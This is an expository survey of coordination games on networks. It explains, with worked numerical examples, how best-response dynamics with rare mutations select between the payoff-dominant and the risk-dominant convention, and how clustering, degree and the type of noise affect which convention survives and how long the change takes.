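# Clustered networks, rare mutations and best response: which convention survives

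## The game, the response rule and the measure of clustering

A coordination game is a situation in which people gain by choosing the same action as those they deal with. For example, it matters little whether a country drives on the left or on the right, provided everyone does the same. A convention is a state in which all or nearly all of a population plays the same action. Most coordination games allow more than one convention, and perfect rationality does not determine which one a population will adopt, because under any of them nobody gains by being the only person to switch.

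Since the early 1990s economists have approached the problem with models of people who have little foresight, respond to what others are doing now, and occasionally make mistakes. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, surveys this work and points out that a person's own contacts often matter more than the population as a whole. Someone choosing a text editor, for example, cares mostly about what their co-authors use. A network describes who deals with whom, and clustering is the extent to which a person's contacts also deal with each other.

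Researchers disagree about whether clustering helps a population reach the convention with the highest payoff. Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, concluded from simulations that it does, especially when the network is divided into communities. Buskens and Snijders (2015), in *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, simulated play on 112,614 small networks and found that populations reached this convention less often when the network was divided into loosely connected groups.

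### Two actions and a threshold

Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, had laboratory volunteers play the following game. Each player picks one action, P or R, and plays it against every neighbour, meaning everyone directly linked to the player. The entries are the player's earnings from one neighbour.

| Player's action | Neighbour plays P | Neighbour plays R |
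|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 3 |

Suppose a share x of a player's neighbours play P. Then P earns an average of 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x per neighbour, and R earns 4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x. P earns more only if x > 2/3, so R is the better choice when the share of neighbours playing R exceeds the threshold q = 1/3. A player with five neighbours, as in the experiment, does best with R if at least two of them play R, and with P otherwise. With three or six neighbours, an exact tie can occur. Antonioni and colleagues assume that a tied player keeps the current action, whereas Weidenholzer assumes that the player chooses at random.

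P is the payoff-dominant action because everyone gets a higher payoff when all choose P than when all choose R (5 against 3). R is the risk-dominant action because it does better on average against evenly split neighbours (3.5 against 3). Both terms come from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, state risk dominance in terms of the loss to a lone deviator. A player who deviates alone loses 5 − 4 = 1 per neighbour under the P convention and 3 − 1 = 2 under the R convention, so R is risk-dominant. The same two losses give the threshold q = 1/(1 + 2).

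One action can have both properties. In a second game, players get 2 for matching on action X, 1 for matching on action Y and 0 for a mismatch. Players are better off if everyone chooses X than if everyone chooses Y, and X is also the better choice against an even split (1 against 0.5). If a share y of the neighbours play X, the advantage of X over Y is 2y − (1 − y) = 3y − 1 per neighbour. In the first game, if a share y play R, the advantage of R over P is (4 − y) − (5 − 4y), which is also 3y − 1. Players who respond only to this difference therefore behave identically in the two games. The same simulation run, with X or R taking over the network, would count as a success for efficiency in the second game and a failure in the first.

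Many apparent conflicts in the literature arise from differences in whether the better-paying action is also risk-dominant. It always is in some of Tomassini and Pestelacci's simulations, which use games that pay nothing for a mismatch. Their other simulations use a grid of payoffs on which the better-paying action is also risk-dominant about half the time. Buskens and Snijders simulated only payoffs for which the better-paying action is not risk-dominant. Different labels add to the confusion. Antonioni and colleagues use α for P, Weidenholzer uses B, and Buskens and Snijders use C.

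The equivalence of the two games depends on how players evaluate payoffs. Mohammadi and colleagues modelled players who meet random opponents and care about both the average and the spread of their possible earnings. A strong enough taste for risk makes P the long-run outcome in games like the first, while X survives in games like the second whatever the players' attitude to risk.

### How players revise their choices

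The network stays fixed, and time runs in steps.

1. One or more players get a chance to revise.
2. A player with that chance looks at the neighbours' current actions and picks whichever action pays most against them. This is the best response. It is myopic, because the player gives no thought to what the neighbours will do next.
3. With a small probability the player picks the other action instead. This is a mutation, and it may stand for an experiment, a slip, or a newcomer who does not know the local habit.

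The number of players who revise at once can matter. If two linked players, one on P and one on R, revise together, each adopts the other's action, and they keep swapping for ever. If only one revises, the two match and the process stops. In Buskens and Snijders' simulations with simultaneous revision, 9.4 per cent of runs ended up alternating between two states. Weidenholzer avoids this by letting each player revise with a probability below one, so that eventually someone keeps their current action and the cycle ends. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, examined how far the selected outcome survives a change in these timing rules.

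Models also differ in how they treat mistakes. Under uniform mutations every mistake has the same probability ε, while under logit noise mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. In *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) write the probability of choosing R as e^(βU_R) / (e^(βU_P) + e^(βU_R)), where U_P and U_R are the player's total payoffs from each action against the current neighbours. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the choice approaches an exact best response.

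A square of four players illustrates the difference between uniform mutations and logit noise. North and South are each linked to East and West, and there are no other links. If everyone plays P, each player earns 10 and would earn 8 by switching, a loss of 2. If everyone plays R, each earns 6 and would earn 2 by switching, a loss of 4. Uniform mutations make these two mistakes equally likely, but under logit noise with β = 1, a player errs about 12 per cent of the time in the P convention and about 1.8 per cent in the R convention.

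### Counting mutations

A population that reaches either convention stays there unless mutations occur. Mutations allow it to leave any state, and in the long run it spends a definite share of its time in each one, wherever it started. A state is stochastically stable if that share does not go to zero as the mutation rate does. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, used this limit to select one convention among several.

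With uniform mutations, we can find the stable state by counting the mutations needed to upset each convention. The chance of m independent mutations close together is of the order of ε^m, so when ε is tiny, the convention that takes more mutations to upset holds nearly all the time.

Suppose the players in the square revise one at a time and all start on P. If North mutates to R, East and West each have one R neighbour out of two, which is above the threshold of one third. If either of them revises before North does, it switches to R and the rest follow. North may revise first and go back to P, but a single mutation can be enough to reach the R convention. Now suppose everyone starts on R and North mutates to P. East and West still have South on R, so they stay on R, and North soon returns to it. The players can reach the P convention only if South also mutates before North goes back, because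 then East and West have only P neighbours. Leaving P therefore takes one mutation and leaving R takes two, so the R convention is stochastically stable.

The same steps give the waiting times. For small ε, the P convention lasts about 1.5/ε revisions on average, and the R convention about 6/ε². If one choice in a hundred is a mutation, P lasts about 150 revisions on average and R about 60,000.

For larger networks, Weidenholzer uses a theorem by the economist Glenn Ellison. The radius of a convention is the fewest mutations that can carry the population out of its basin of attraction, the set of states from which best responses lead back to it. The coradius is the number of mutations needed to reach the convention from the least favourable starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is stochastically stable, and the expected time to reach it is at most of the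 order of 1/ε raised to the power of the coradius. For R in the square, the radius is 2 and the coradius is 1. A refinement of the theorem covers routes through intermediate stable states. Mutations along such a route can occur one by one, with the population settling in a stable state in between, so the change happens much sooner than if they all had to occur together.

Counting mutations works only if mutation rates are comparable everywhere, as Bergin and Lipman (1996) showed in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. In their example everyone plays everyone, and q is 2/5. A large population then needs mutations by about two fifths of its members to leave P and by about three fifths to leave R, so equal rates favour R. But people in the P convention already get the highest payoff in the game and have little reason to experiment. If their mutation rate is ε^a while the rate near the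 R convention is ε, the prediction changes to P once a exceeds 3/2. Multiplying one of the rates by a constant, such as three, would not change the prediction; the rates have to shrink at different speeds. Bergin and Lipman also proved that, in general, suitably chosen mutation rates can support any long-run prediction that the process without mutations allows.

Logit noise also makes error rates depend on the state, but in the running game this favours R, because players lose more payoff from a mistake in the R convention. It can also change which sequence of mistakes is most likely to lead out of a convention. From all-R in the square, mutations by North and South lose 4 each, for a total of 8. If North, East and South err in turn, the losses are 4, 1 and 1, because East and South each already have one neighbour on P. These three mistakes, with a total loss of 6, are more likely than the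 two with a total of 8.

### Measuring clustering

A player's degree, k, is the number of neighbours the player has. Clustering around a player is measured by the share of pairs of the player's neighbours that are directly linked. Tomassini and Pestelacci write this share as 2E/(k(k − 1)), where E is the number of links among the neighbours. The clustering coefficient, C, is the average of this share over all players.

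In the square, no player's two neighbours are linked to each other, so C = 0. Adding a link between North and South gives North three neighbours and so three pairs of neighbours. East–South and South–West are linked but East–West is not, so North scores 2/3. South also scores 2/3. East's only neighbours are North and South, who are now linked, so East scores 1, as does West. The coefficient is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/6.

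That link also raised the degree of North and South from two to three. One R neighbour was enough to tip North towards R before, but now it produces an exact tie. Comparing the two squares would therefore confuse the effect of clustering with that of degree. Antonioni and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone five neighbours in both of their 20-person networks. In one, each person was linked to the four other members of a tight group and to one outsider. Six of the ten pairs of each person's neighbours were linked to each other, so C = 0.6. The other network was random, with C = 0.15. In large random networks C is close to k/N, where N is the number of players, so a random network of a thousand people with six contacts each would have a C of about 0.006.

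Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two players, averaged over all pairs. It depends on the whole network, whereas clustering describes a player's immediate surroundings. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, in *Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks* (1998), found that a network can be as clustered as a regular lattice and still have paths nearly as short as those of a random network.

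High clustering also does not mean that a network divides into groups. If people are arranged in a large circle and each is linked to the two nearest people on each side, C is 1/2, not far below the 0.6 of the laboratory network, yet no boundary divides the circle into groups. Buskens and Snijders measure division into groups directly using segmentation, which is the share of player pairs without a direct link that are three or more steps apart.

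### The limit and the wait

Clustering could affect which convention wins as mutations become vanishingly rare, or which one a population holds after a realistic time. Even if we know which convention wins in the limit, we may know little about how long a population takes to reach it.

Under logit noise with one player revising at a time, each pattern of play can be given a score that determines its long-run probability. Each link adds 2 to the score if both ends play R, 1 if both play P and 0 if they differ. Whenever a player switches, the total score changes by exactly as much as that player's earnings. Game theorists call such a score a potential, and Wang and colleagues use one to work out the long-run probability of each pattern, which is proportional to e raised to β times its score. The R convention gives every link the top score, and on a connected network no other pattern does. As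 β grows, the probability of the R convention therefore approaches 1, however clustered the network is. Under this rule, clustering can change only how long the population takes to reach that convention.

Uniform mutations allow no such shortcut, and the count may differ between networks. The wait depends on the network under either rule. Each extra simultaneous mutation that a population needs multiplies the wait by a factor of order 1/ε, so a convention that would lose in the limit can last longer than any period of practical interest.

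Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, took it as known that R wins in the long run and studied how quickly this happens. They found that convergence is slow on highly connected networks with long-range links and fast on sparsely connected, low-dimensional ones. Clustering does not distinguish these two classes, since a square grid in which each player has four neighbours is low-dimensional but has a clustering coefficient of zero.

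## A population in which everyone meets everyone

A complete network links every player to every other. Much of the early theory of conventions assumed this structure, which keeps the mathematics simple because a player needs to know only how many people play each action, not who they are.

Biologists already called a strategy in such populations evolutionarily stable if a few mutants cannot spread once nearly everyone uses it. In the running game, P and R both pass this test, since a lone deviator from either convention earns less than everyone else. Foster and Young (1990) argued in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the test does not capture long-run stability when chance keeps disturbing a population, and they introduced stochastic stability to do so.

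Mailath and colleagues applied this idea to a finite population in which players move toward the action that currently earns more, while mutations can occur in every period. In Young's model, a few people are drawn at random from a large population each period. They look at a sample of past play, choose the best response to it, and occasionally make a mistake. Young found that in games with two players and two actions, the stochastically stable conventions are essentially the risk-dominant ones, but in larger games the two can differ.

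### Thirty players

Suppose 30 people play the running game, so that each has 29 neighbours, and everyone starts on P. A player prefers R when more than a third of those neighbours play it, so at least ten must do so. If ten people mutate to R, each of the other 20 sees ten R players and wants to switch to R, but each mutant sees only nine and wants to return to P. If players revise one at a time in random order, the first to revise is one of the 20 with probability 2/3. That player's switch brings the number of R players to eleven, and everyone then prefers R.

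If everyone starts on R, a player prefers P only when at most nine of the other 29 still play R. The number of R players must therefore fall to ten, which takes 20 mutations. Both routes pass through the same state, with ten players on R and 20 on P, which is ten mutations from the P convention and 20 from the R convention. R is therefore stochastically stable. Weidenholzer explains that this holds generally because fewer than half the population must change to establish the risk-dominant convention and more than half to upset it.

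Both numbers grow in proportion to the population. With 300 players they are 100 and 200. The table gives the average time a population takes to move from each convention to the other if one randomly chosen player revises at a time, each player revises once a day on average, and one choice in 100 is a mutation.

| Players | Mutations to leave P | Mutations to leave R | Average wait to leave P | Average wait to leave R |
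|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 years | 15,000 years |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 230 years | 22 billion years |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 1.7 billion years | more than 10^29 years |

A larger population offers more ways for mutations to coincide. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten people out of 30, and this greatly shortens the wait to leave P. But every three extra players add one to the number of mutations required, and at this size that multiplies the wait by about 14. Although R wins in the limit, 30 people who start on P will in practice stay there.

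All three populations have a clustering coefficient of 1, the highest possible value. The wait to leave P still ranges from 1.5 years to 1.7 billion years because the number of neighbours differs, so high clustering alone does not make a convention easy to change. If clustering helps, it can help only where neighbourhoods are small, as on the ring that Glenn Ellison studied, where the wait does not grow with the population.

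Hansen and Kaarbøe (1998), in *Equilibrium Selection and the Rate of Convergence in Coordination Games*, accepted that convergence can be too slow to matter in practice, but they found an exception. Their players choose among several ranked actions and try to match the population's average choice. The average usually falls between two actions, so players have to round it. If they round up readily enough, one mutant who chooses a higher action can lead everyone to move up one action, however large the population. The running game converges slowly because a fixed share of the population must deviate at about the same time.

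### When some mistakes are rarer than others

Comparing ten mutations with 20 assumes that people err equally often under both conventions, so Bergin and Lipman's objection applies here too. With their mutation rates of ε^a near P and ε near R, the probability of leaving P is of order ε^(10a) and that of leaving R is of order ε^20, so P wins in the limit if a is greater than 2. If people near R mutate in one choice in 100, a exceeds 2 when people near P mutate in fewer than one in 10,000.

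If a is exactly 2, the constant factor in the mutation rate also affects how much time the population spends on each convention. With a mutation rate of 0.9ε² near P, for example, it spends about 74 per cent of its time on P. Bergin and Lipman's general proof uses a similar idea. If the mutation rate in one convention were zero, the population would never leave it. As the relative rates vary between such extremes, the long-run shares of time take every possible value.

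This objection concerns the limit and changes little for a population that starts on R. If mutations are rarer near P, P lasts longer, but leaving R still takes 20 mutations, which occur there at the same rate as before.

Bergin and Lipman argued that modelers cannot justify a prediction without explaining why mistakes happen. They did not defend any particular pattern of mistakes. They noted that people may err more in complicated situations and less with experience, but that someone who regards mutations as pure noise could reasonably assume equal rates.

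One reply is to derive mistakes from payoffs. *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents* (Myatt and Wallace, 2002) models players with different tastes. According to Weidenholzer, random noise affects each player's payoffs rather than the choice itself, and the resulting behaviour takes the logit form. An apparent mistake is then a sensible choice by someone with unusual tastes at that moment.

For the 30 players, this reply strengthens the case for R. The first person to leave P gives up a payoff of 29, or 1 per neighbour. The second gives up 26 and the tenth only 2, so the ten together give up 155. The first person to leave R gives up 58 and the twentieth gives up 1, so the twenty together give up 590. Leaving R therefore takes only twice as many mutations as leaving P, but the total loss of payoff is nearly four times as large.

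In Bergin and Lipman's example, people are more careful when they already earn more, as they do under P. Under logit noise, they are instead more careful when they would lose more by deviating, as they would under R. Theory alone cannot decide between these assumptions, but laboratory records of people's mistakes can help.

Another reply is to restrict who meets whom. Weidenholzer reports that, according to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, the form of the noise stops mattering in large populations where players have only a few neighbours and R can spread from a small cluster.

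Weidenholzer also reports a criticism by Kim and Wong, who showed that adding an action nobody has any reason to choose can change the prediction. Suppose the 30 players can also choose D, which earns 0 against P or R and −1 against another D. Against a D player, P earns 60 and R earns 0. R always earns more than D, so people choose D only by mistake. If one person in the R convention makes that mistake, each of the others faces 28 R players and one D player. P now earns 28 + 60 = 88 and R earns 84, so the others prefer P. One mutation can therefore be enough to leave R, while leaving P still takes ten, so P becomes the stochastically stable convention.

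### Random pairs and imitation

Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo (1996) obtained the payoff-dominant convention without changing the payoffs or the mutation rates. As Weidenholzer explains, their players meet in random pairs and imitate whatever has been successful, instead of working out a best response.

Imitation alone does not explain the result. Weidenholzer credits the economist William Sandholm with observing that the original model of Mailath and colleagues already involves a kind of imitation, because players adopt the action with the higher average earnings. In that model, everyone plays everyone else before comparing earnings. With 30 players in the running game, leaving P under this rule takes ten mutations and leaving R takes 21, so R still survives.

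Suppose the 30 players form 15 random pairs each round, and everyone then copies the action that earned more on average. Under the R convention everyone earns 3. If two people mutate to P and are paired with each other, they earn 5 each, and the whole population copies them. Two mutations are therefore enough to move the population from R to P, whatever its size. Leaving P takes at least seven, because six R players can at best tie with the P players. If seven R players all meet P players, they earn 4 each, their partners earn 1, and the other 16 P players earn 5. P players then average about 3.8, just below the 4 that R players earn.

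P therefore wins in the limit, and the population also reaches it quickly. If one choice in 100 is a mutation, two mutants appear together and meet about once in 900 rounds. But this success depends on people mistaking luck for a better action. Imitators look only at what each action earned, and the two mutants did well only because they met each other. A player who knew the payoffs and saw 28 people on R would stay on R.

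### Attitudes to risk

Random pairing also makes earnings uncertain, so players' attitudes to risk can affect what they choose. Mohammadi and colleagues included these attitudes in the response rule. A player values an uncertain payoff Z at (1/θ) ln E[e^(θZ)], where E is the average over possible opponents. As θ approaches zero, this value becomes the ordinary average. A positive θ describes a risk-seeking player and gives extra weight to high payoffs, while a negative θ gives extra weight to low ones.

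Against an evenly split population, P yields 5 or 1 with equal probability, and R yields 4 or 3. A risk-neutral player chooses R. Risk-seekers like the wider spread of P, and at θ ≈ 0.28 both gambles are worth about 3.54. For larger values of θ, players prefer P even when slightly fewer than half the population play it. Under uniform mutations, it then takes fewer mutations to reach P than to leave it, so P is stochastically stable in large populations. For smaller values of θ, including all negative ones, R is stochastically stable instead.

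The same switch happens under logit noise, but it requires a stronger preference for risk. In Mohammadi and colleagues' analysis, the winner under this noise depends on the difference in value between the two actions, averaged over every possible split of the population between them. For the running game, this average changes sign at θ ≈ 0.42.

Attitude to risk has this effect only because players don't know whom they will meet. A player who played all 29 others and collected the total payoff would face no gamble once the others' actions were known, so attitude to risk would make no difference.

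People also differ in their willingness to take risks. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, divided a population into two groups that meet each other at random. Members of the more risk-seeking group, a share p of the population, prefer P once a share τ₁ of everyone plays it. The others require a larger share, τ₂. If p lies between τ₁ and τ₂, the population can settle with the first group playing P and the second playing R.

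In a large population of N players, it takes about τ₁N mutations to move from the R convention to the split state and (p − τ₁)N to move back. Leaving the split state for R therefore takes more mutations than entering it from R if p > 2τ₁. It takes (1 − τ₂)N mutations to move from the P convention to the split state and (τ₂ − p)N to move back, so leaving for P takes more mutations than entering from P if p < 2τ₂ − 1. If both conditions hold, the split state alone is stochastically stable. This is possible only if τ₂ exceeds τ₁ by more than one half.

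The paper's example uses the running game with 1 subtracted from every payoff, which does not affect anyone's choices. Of 100 players, 30 are strongly risk-seeking (θ = 2) and prefer P once three people play it. The other 70 are risk-averse (θ = −0.5) and prefer P only once 88 people play it. Moving from R to the split state takes three mutations, and moving back takes 28. Moving from P to the split state takes 13, and moving back takes 58. With the running game's original payoffs, players in the split state earn 2.97 on average, less than the 3 they would earn if all played R and far less than the 5 if all played P. Two actions can therefore persist together in a network with no separate groups, purely because people evaluate risk differently.

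Mohammadi and colleagues also considered how a planner might bring such a population to P. If all 100 players are initially risk-neutral, making 34 of them strongly risk-seeking is enough for P to be the only stochastically stable state. Adding new risk-seekers instead would take 51. Making six to 32 of the original players strongly risk-seeking makes the split state stable and lowers average earnings below those of the R convention.

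These results concern the limit, and the paper gives no waiting times. With 34 converts, three mutations can move the population from R to the split state, and this would happen soon if one choice in 100 were a mutation. Moving from there to P requires 33 more risk-neutral players to choose P by mistake at about the same time. Within any realistic period, the population would probably remain split, earning an average of 3.01 instead of 3.

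## A ring of overlapping neighbourhoods

When everyone in a population meets everyone else, change is slow because a fixed share of the population must deviate at about the same time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied how the outcome depends on who meets whom. In the best-known version of the model, players stand in a circle and each plays the k nearest players, half on each side. These neighbourhoods overlap, so a change in one can spread to the next. *Fuzzy Conventions* (2021) credits Ellison with first showing that a risk-dominant action can spread this way from a few deviators to everyone through best responses alone.

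If each player revises once a day on average and one choice in 100 is a mutation, 30 people who all deal with each other take 1.7 billion years on average to leave P. On a ring where each has four neighbours, they take about four months.

### How R spreads

With k = 4, each player has two neighbours on each side. R is the better choice when more than a third of a player's neighbours play it, which here means at least two of the four. Suppose everyone plays P until three adjacent players mutate to R, after which all players revise at once in every period.

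| Period | Part of the ring |
|---|---|
| 0 | P P P P R R R P P P P |
| 1 | P P P R R R R R P P P |
| 2 | P P R R R R R R R P P |

Each of the three mutants has the other two as neighbours, so all three stay on R. The P player just outside the block is linked to its two nearest members and switches to R. The next player along is linked to only one member and stays on P for another period. The block therefore grows by one player at each end per period, and it would convert a ring of 1,000 players in 499 periods without further mutation.

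Two adjacent mutants are not enough if everyone revises at once. Each sees only one R player, the other mutant, and returns to P. The players on either side of the pair see both mutants and switch to R. In the next period the original two see two R players and the outer two see none, so the original two return to R and the outer two to P. The pattern repeats for ever unless another mutation disturbs it.

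If players revise one at a time, two adjacent mutants can be enough for R to spread. The two mutants now prefer P and the players on either side of them prefer R, so four players want to change. If a mutant revises first, it returns to P and the other soon follows. If one of the outer players revises first, there are three adjacent R players and the block can only grow. Each outcome has a probability of one half.

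Weidenholzer gives the general argument. Because R is risk-dominant, a player always prefers it when half of their k neighbours play it. A player just outside a block of k/2 R players has all of them as neighbours and will prefer R too, so k/2 adjacent mutants can be enough to convert the ring, however many players it has.

### Why P does not spread back

A block of P players on an R ring shrinks from its ends. With k = 4, the P player at each end of the block has two P neighbours on one side and two R neighbours on the other. Two R neighbours are enough to make this player switch to R, which leaves the next P player at the end. If everyone revises at once, a block of 100 P players disappears in 50 periods.

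Mutations can establish P only if they break up every run of three adjacent R players at the same time. Three adjacent R players never leave R through best responses, because each neighbours the other two, and they convert everyone else to R. On a ring of 30, breaking up every such run takes at least ten mutations.

Ten mutations are one too few. If every third player mutates, the remaining R players still form a closed chain around the ring in which each has two R neighbours, so they stay on R and the mutants return to it. An eleventh mutation breaks the chain. The R players on either side of the gap then have only one R neighbour each and prefer P. If the R players switch one after another from there before the mutants revise, the population reaches P. With 300 players, the same reasoning gives 101 mutations.

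Leaving R thus takes fewer mutations on this ring than in a complete network, where it takes 20 in a population of 30. But leaving P takes only two on the ring, however large the population, compared with ten in that complete network. Weidenholzer reports Ellison's result that R is the only stochastically stable convention on any ring with more than (k/2 + 1)² players, a threshold of nine for k = 4 and 36 for k = 10.

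The asymmetry does not depend on the ring's shape. According to *Fuzzy Conventions*, the economist Stephen Morris showed that best responses cannot spread a risk-dominated action, such as P in the running game, on any network. His result applies to infinite networks with a finite group of initial adopters, so small networks can be exceptions.

### How long the change takes

Two mutants up to four places apart can start a block, but the farther apart they are, the less likely they are to succeed. Across all these distances, blocks that go on to spread start at a rate of about 2.8ε² per player per day when ε is small. With one mutation in 100 choices, that is about once in ten years for each player. In a ring of 30, the first such block starts after about 118 days and then takes about two weeks to reach everyone.

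A larger ring has more places where a block can start. With 300 players, the first block appears after about 12 days on average. In a very large ring, many blocks grow at the same time until they meet. Half of the players are on R after about 50 days, whether the ring has 10,000 players or a million. In the complete network, every three extra players multiply the wait by about 14.

In *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016) explain how Ellison originally proved that the wait stays bounded. He considered a small neighbourhood in the worst case, where nobody outside it ever plays R. Even then, mutations and best responses will, with high probability, bring everyone inside to R within some fixed time, because noise breaks up clusters of P but not small clusters of R. The whole ring is made up of such neighbourhoods, and the links between them can only speed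 up the change.

These waits hold for a given mutation rate, and they still grow without limit as mutations become rarer. If one choice in 1,000 were a mutation, the wait in the ring of 30 would be about 32 years, while the wait in the complete network would grow by a factor of about ten billion.

In the running game, this speed harms the players. Everyone on the ring earns 20 per round under P but only 12 under R, and overlapping neighbourhoods move them from P to R within months.

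### Radius, coradius and change in small steps

*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* (Ellison 2000) introduced the radius and coradius method used for the square of four players. On the ring of 30 with k = 4, leaving R takes at least 11 mutations (its radius) and reaching it takes at most two (its coradius). For small ε, the population keeps returning to R within a time of order 1/ε² and then stays for a time of at least order 1/ε¹¹. The share of time it spends elsewhere is therefore at most of order ε⁹, which vanishes as mutations become rare.

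The coradius can make a change look much slower than it is. Weidenholzer repeats Ellison's example of a mouse that needs two mutations to evolve into a bat. The first gives it a flap of skin. If a mouse with a flap can survive, the second mutation can come at any later time, and the change takes about 200 generations when each mutation has a one in 100 chance per generation. If a mouse with a flap cannot survive, both mutations have to occur together, which takes about 10,000 generations.

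Small steps of this kind appear on a ring if players lose some payoff when they change their action. Suppose 30 players have two neighbours each, and switching reduces a player's payoff by 1.5. A P player at the edge of an R block earns 6 and would earn 7 from R. This gain of 1 is less than the loss from switching, so the player keeps P and the edge no longer moves. A P player between two R players still switches, because R would earn 6 instead of 2. Moving the whole ring from P to R therefore takes at least 15 mutations, one for every second player.

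However, these mutations need not happen at the same time. If players 1 and 3 mutate and player 2 then switches, the three form a block that lasts. Player 5 can mutate much later, and if player 4 switches before player 5 goes back, the block has five members. In this way, the population passes through 13 stable states, with blocks of 3, 5 and so on up to 27 players, before the last mutation completes the change.

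Ellison's modified coradius subtracts the radius of each intermediate stable state from the number of mutations on the route. Here each of the 13 intermediate states has a radius of 1, so the result is 15 − 13 = 2, and the wait is of order 1/ε² instead of 1/ε¹⁵. The subtraction makes sense because a stable state with a radius of 1 lasts for a time of order 1/ε. That is long enough for a mutation to occur at the right place, so the chance of moving forward before falling back does not shrink to zero as ε does.

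The switching cost also removes R's advantage. Blocks of P no longer shrink, and the population can move from R to P through the same kind of steps. R now has a radius of 2, which is no larger than its modified coradius, so the theorem does not show that R is selected. Without the switching cost, R can spread without resting places, because best responses extend a block of R once it has started.

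When the chance of a mistake depends on payoffs, you can no longer identify the most likely route by counting mutations. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, therefore restated the theorem in terms of the probability of each route. A resting place makes change faster if the chance of reaching it, multiplied by the chance of going on from there, exceeds the chance of making the whole change directly. Norman proved that under this condition the most likely route passes through the resting place.

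### Other kinds of noise

The ring also weakens the objections to the complete network. With Bergin and Lipman's mutation rates of ε^a near P and ε near R, P wins in a complete network of 30 players once a exceeds 2. On the ring with k = 4, the probability of leaving P is of order ε^(2a) and that of leaving R is of order ε¹¹, so P wins only if a exceeds 5.5. With 300 players, a would have to exceed 50. The threshold rises because leaving R takes more mutations on a larger ring, while reaching it still takes only two. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi's result for large populations is based on this difference.

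This preserves the prediction for the limit, but the waiting time is still sensitive to the noise. If a is 2, people near P mutate once in 10,000 choices instead of once in 100, and the ring of 30 takes more than 3,000 years to leave P.

In the complete network, a single player choosing the useless action D by mistake could turn everyone from R to P. On the ring, only the four neighbours of the player who chooses D have a reason to switch to P. The players beyond them still have two R neighbours and stay on R. Once the D player revises, the P block shrinks and disappears. Weidenholzer showed that R remains the long-run prediction in large rings even when such actions are available.

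Mutation rates may also fall over time, for example as people gain experience. *On the convergence of evolution processes with time-varying mutations and local interaction* (2016) finds that R still emerges under both local and uniform matching if the rates do not fall to zero too fast. With falling rates, however, R may emerge no faster under local matching than under uniform matching.

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, argued that rapid change does not require local interaction. They held logit noise at a fixed level instead of letting it vanish. If people in the initial convention make mistakes about 5 per cent of the time, most of a fully mixed population adopts the risk-dominant action within about 20 to 50 revisions per person, which is about as long as it takes in models with local interaction.

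The speed arises because each logit mistake makes further ones more likely. As more people play R, the others lose less payoff by choosing it, so they choose it more often. In the running game, if players respond to their average payoff per neighbour, this process carries a large population to R when the initial error rate is above about 4.3 per cent. At 1 per cent, the share of R players settles just above 1 per cent, and the population remains near P for a very long time. Uniform mutations do not have this effect, because their rate stays the same however many people play R. The ring is therefore much faster only if mistakes are fairly rare or insensitive to payoffs.

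### What shared neighbours do

On a ring that is large compared with k, the clustering coefficient is

C = 3(k − 2) / (4(k − 1)).

With k = 4, a player's four neighbours form six pairs, and three of these pairs are directly linked, so C = 0.5. With k = 10, the formula gives 0.667. Cartwright (2004), in *Contagion and the Emergence of Convention in Small Worlds*, measured 0.666 on a simulated ring of 1,000 players with ten neighbours each.

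The table below compares rings of 30 players in the running game. In the last row, every player is a neighbour of every other player, so the ring is a complete network.

| Neighbours (k) | C | Fewest mutations to leave P | Order of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/ε |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/ε² |
| 10 | 0.667 | 4 | 1/ε⁴ |
| 29 | 1 | 10 | 1/ε¹⁰ |

The rings with higher clustering change more slowly because adding neighbours raises both clustering and the number of R players each person must see before switching.

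R can spread without clustering, and it spreads fastest on the ring that has none. With k = 2, a single R neighbour makes up half of a player's contacts, which is above the threshold of one third. If one player mutates to R, both neighbours want to switch to R, and the mutant wants to return to P. One of the neighbours revises before the mutant does with probability 2/3, and the resulting pair of R players then persists and grows. With one mutation in 100 choices, half of a very large ring plays R after about ten days, compared with 50 days for k = 4.

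Overlap begins to matter when a player needs more than one R neighbour to switch. On the ring with k = 4, the player just outside an R block is linked to two of its members, who are also linked to each other, so the overlap provides the two R neighbours needed to switch. Suppose instead that three R players form a chain in a network where everyone has four neighbours but no outsider is linked to more than one of the three. The outsiders then stay on P. The two ends of the chain have only one R neighbour each, so they return to P, and the middle player follows.

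Ellison and colleagues studied a population in which half of this overlap is missing. The players stand on a ring, and a player who revises looks at the two adjacent players and two others drawn at random from the whole population. The risk-dominant action, R, is the best response if at least two of the four play it. When few people play R, a player at the end of an R block usually sees one R player and three P players, and so returns to P. Small blocks therefore tend to shrink from their edges, even though the sample size and threshold are the same as before. The researchers proved that R still takes over quickly in populations of any size if the mutation rate is above 6.5 per cent, because mutations and random draws that happen to include enough R players then produce new R players faster than the blocks lose them.

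## Random networks with almost no clustering

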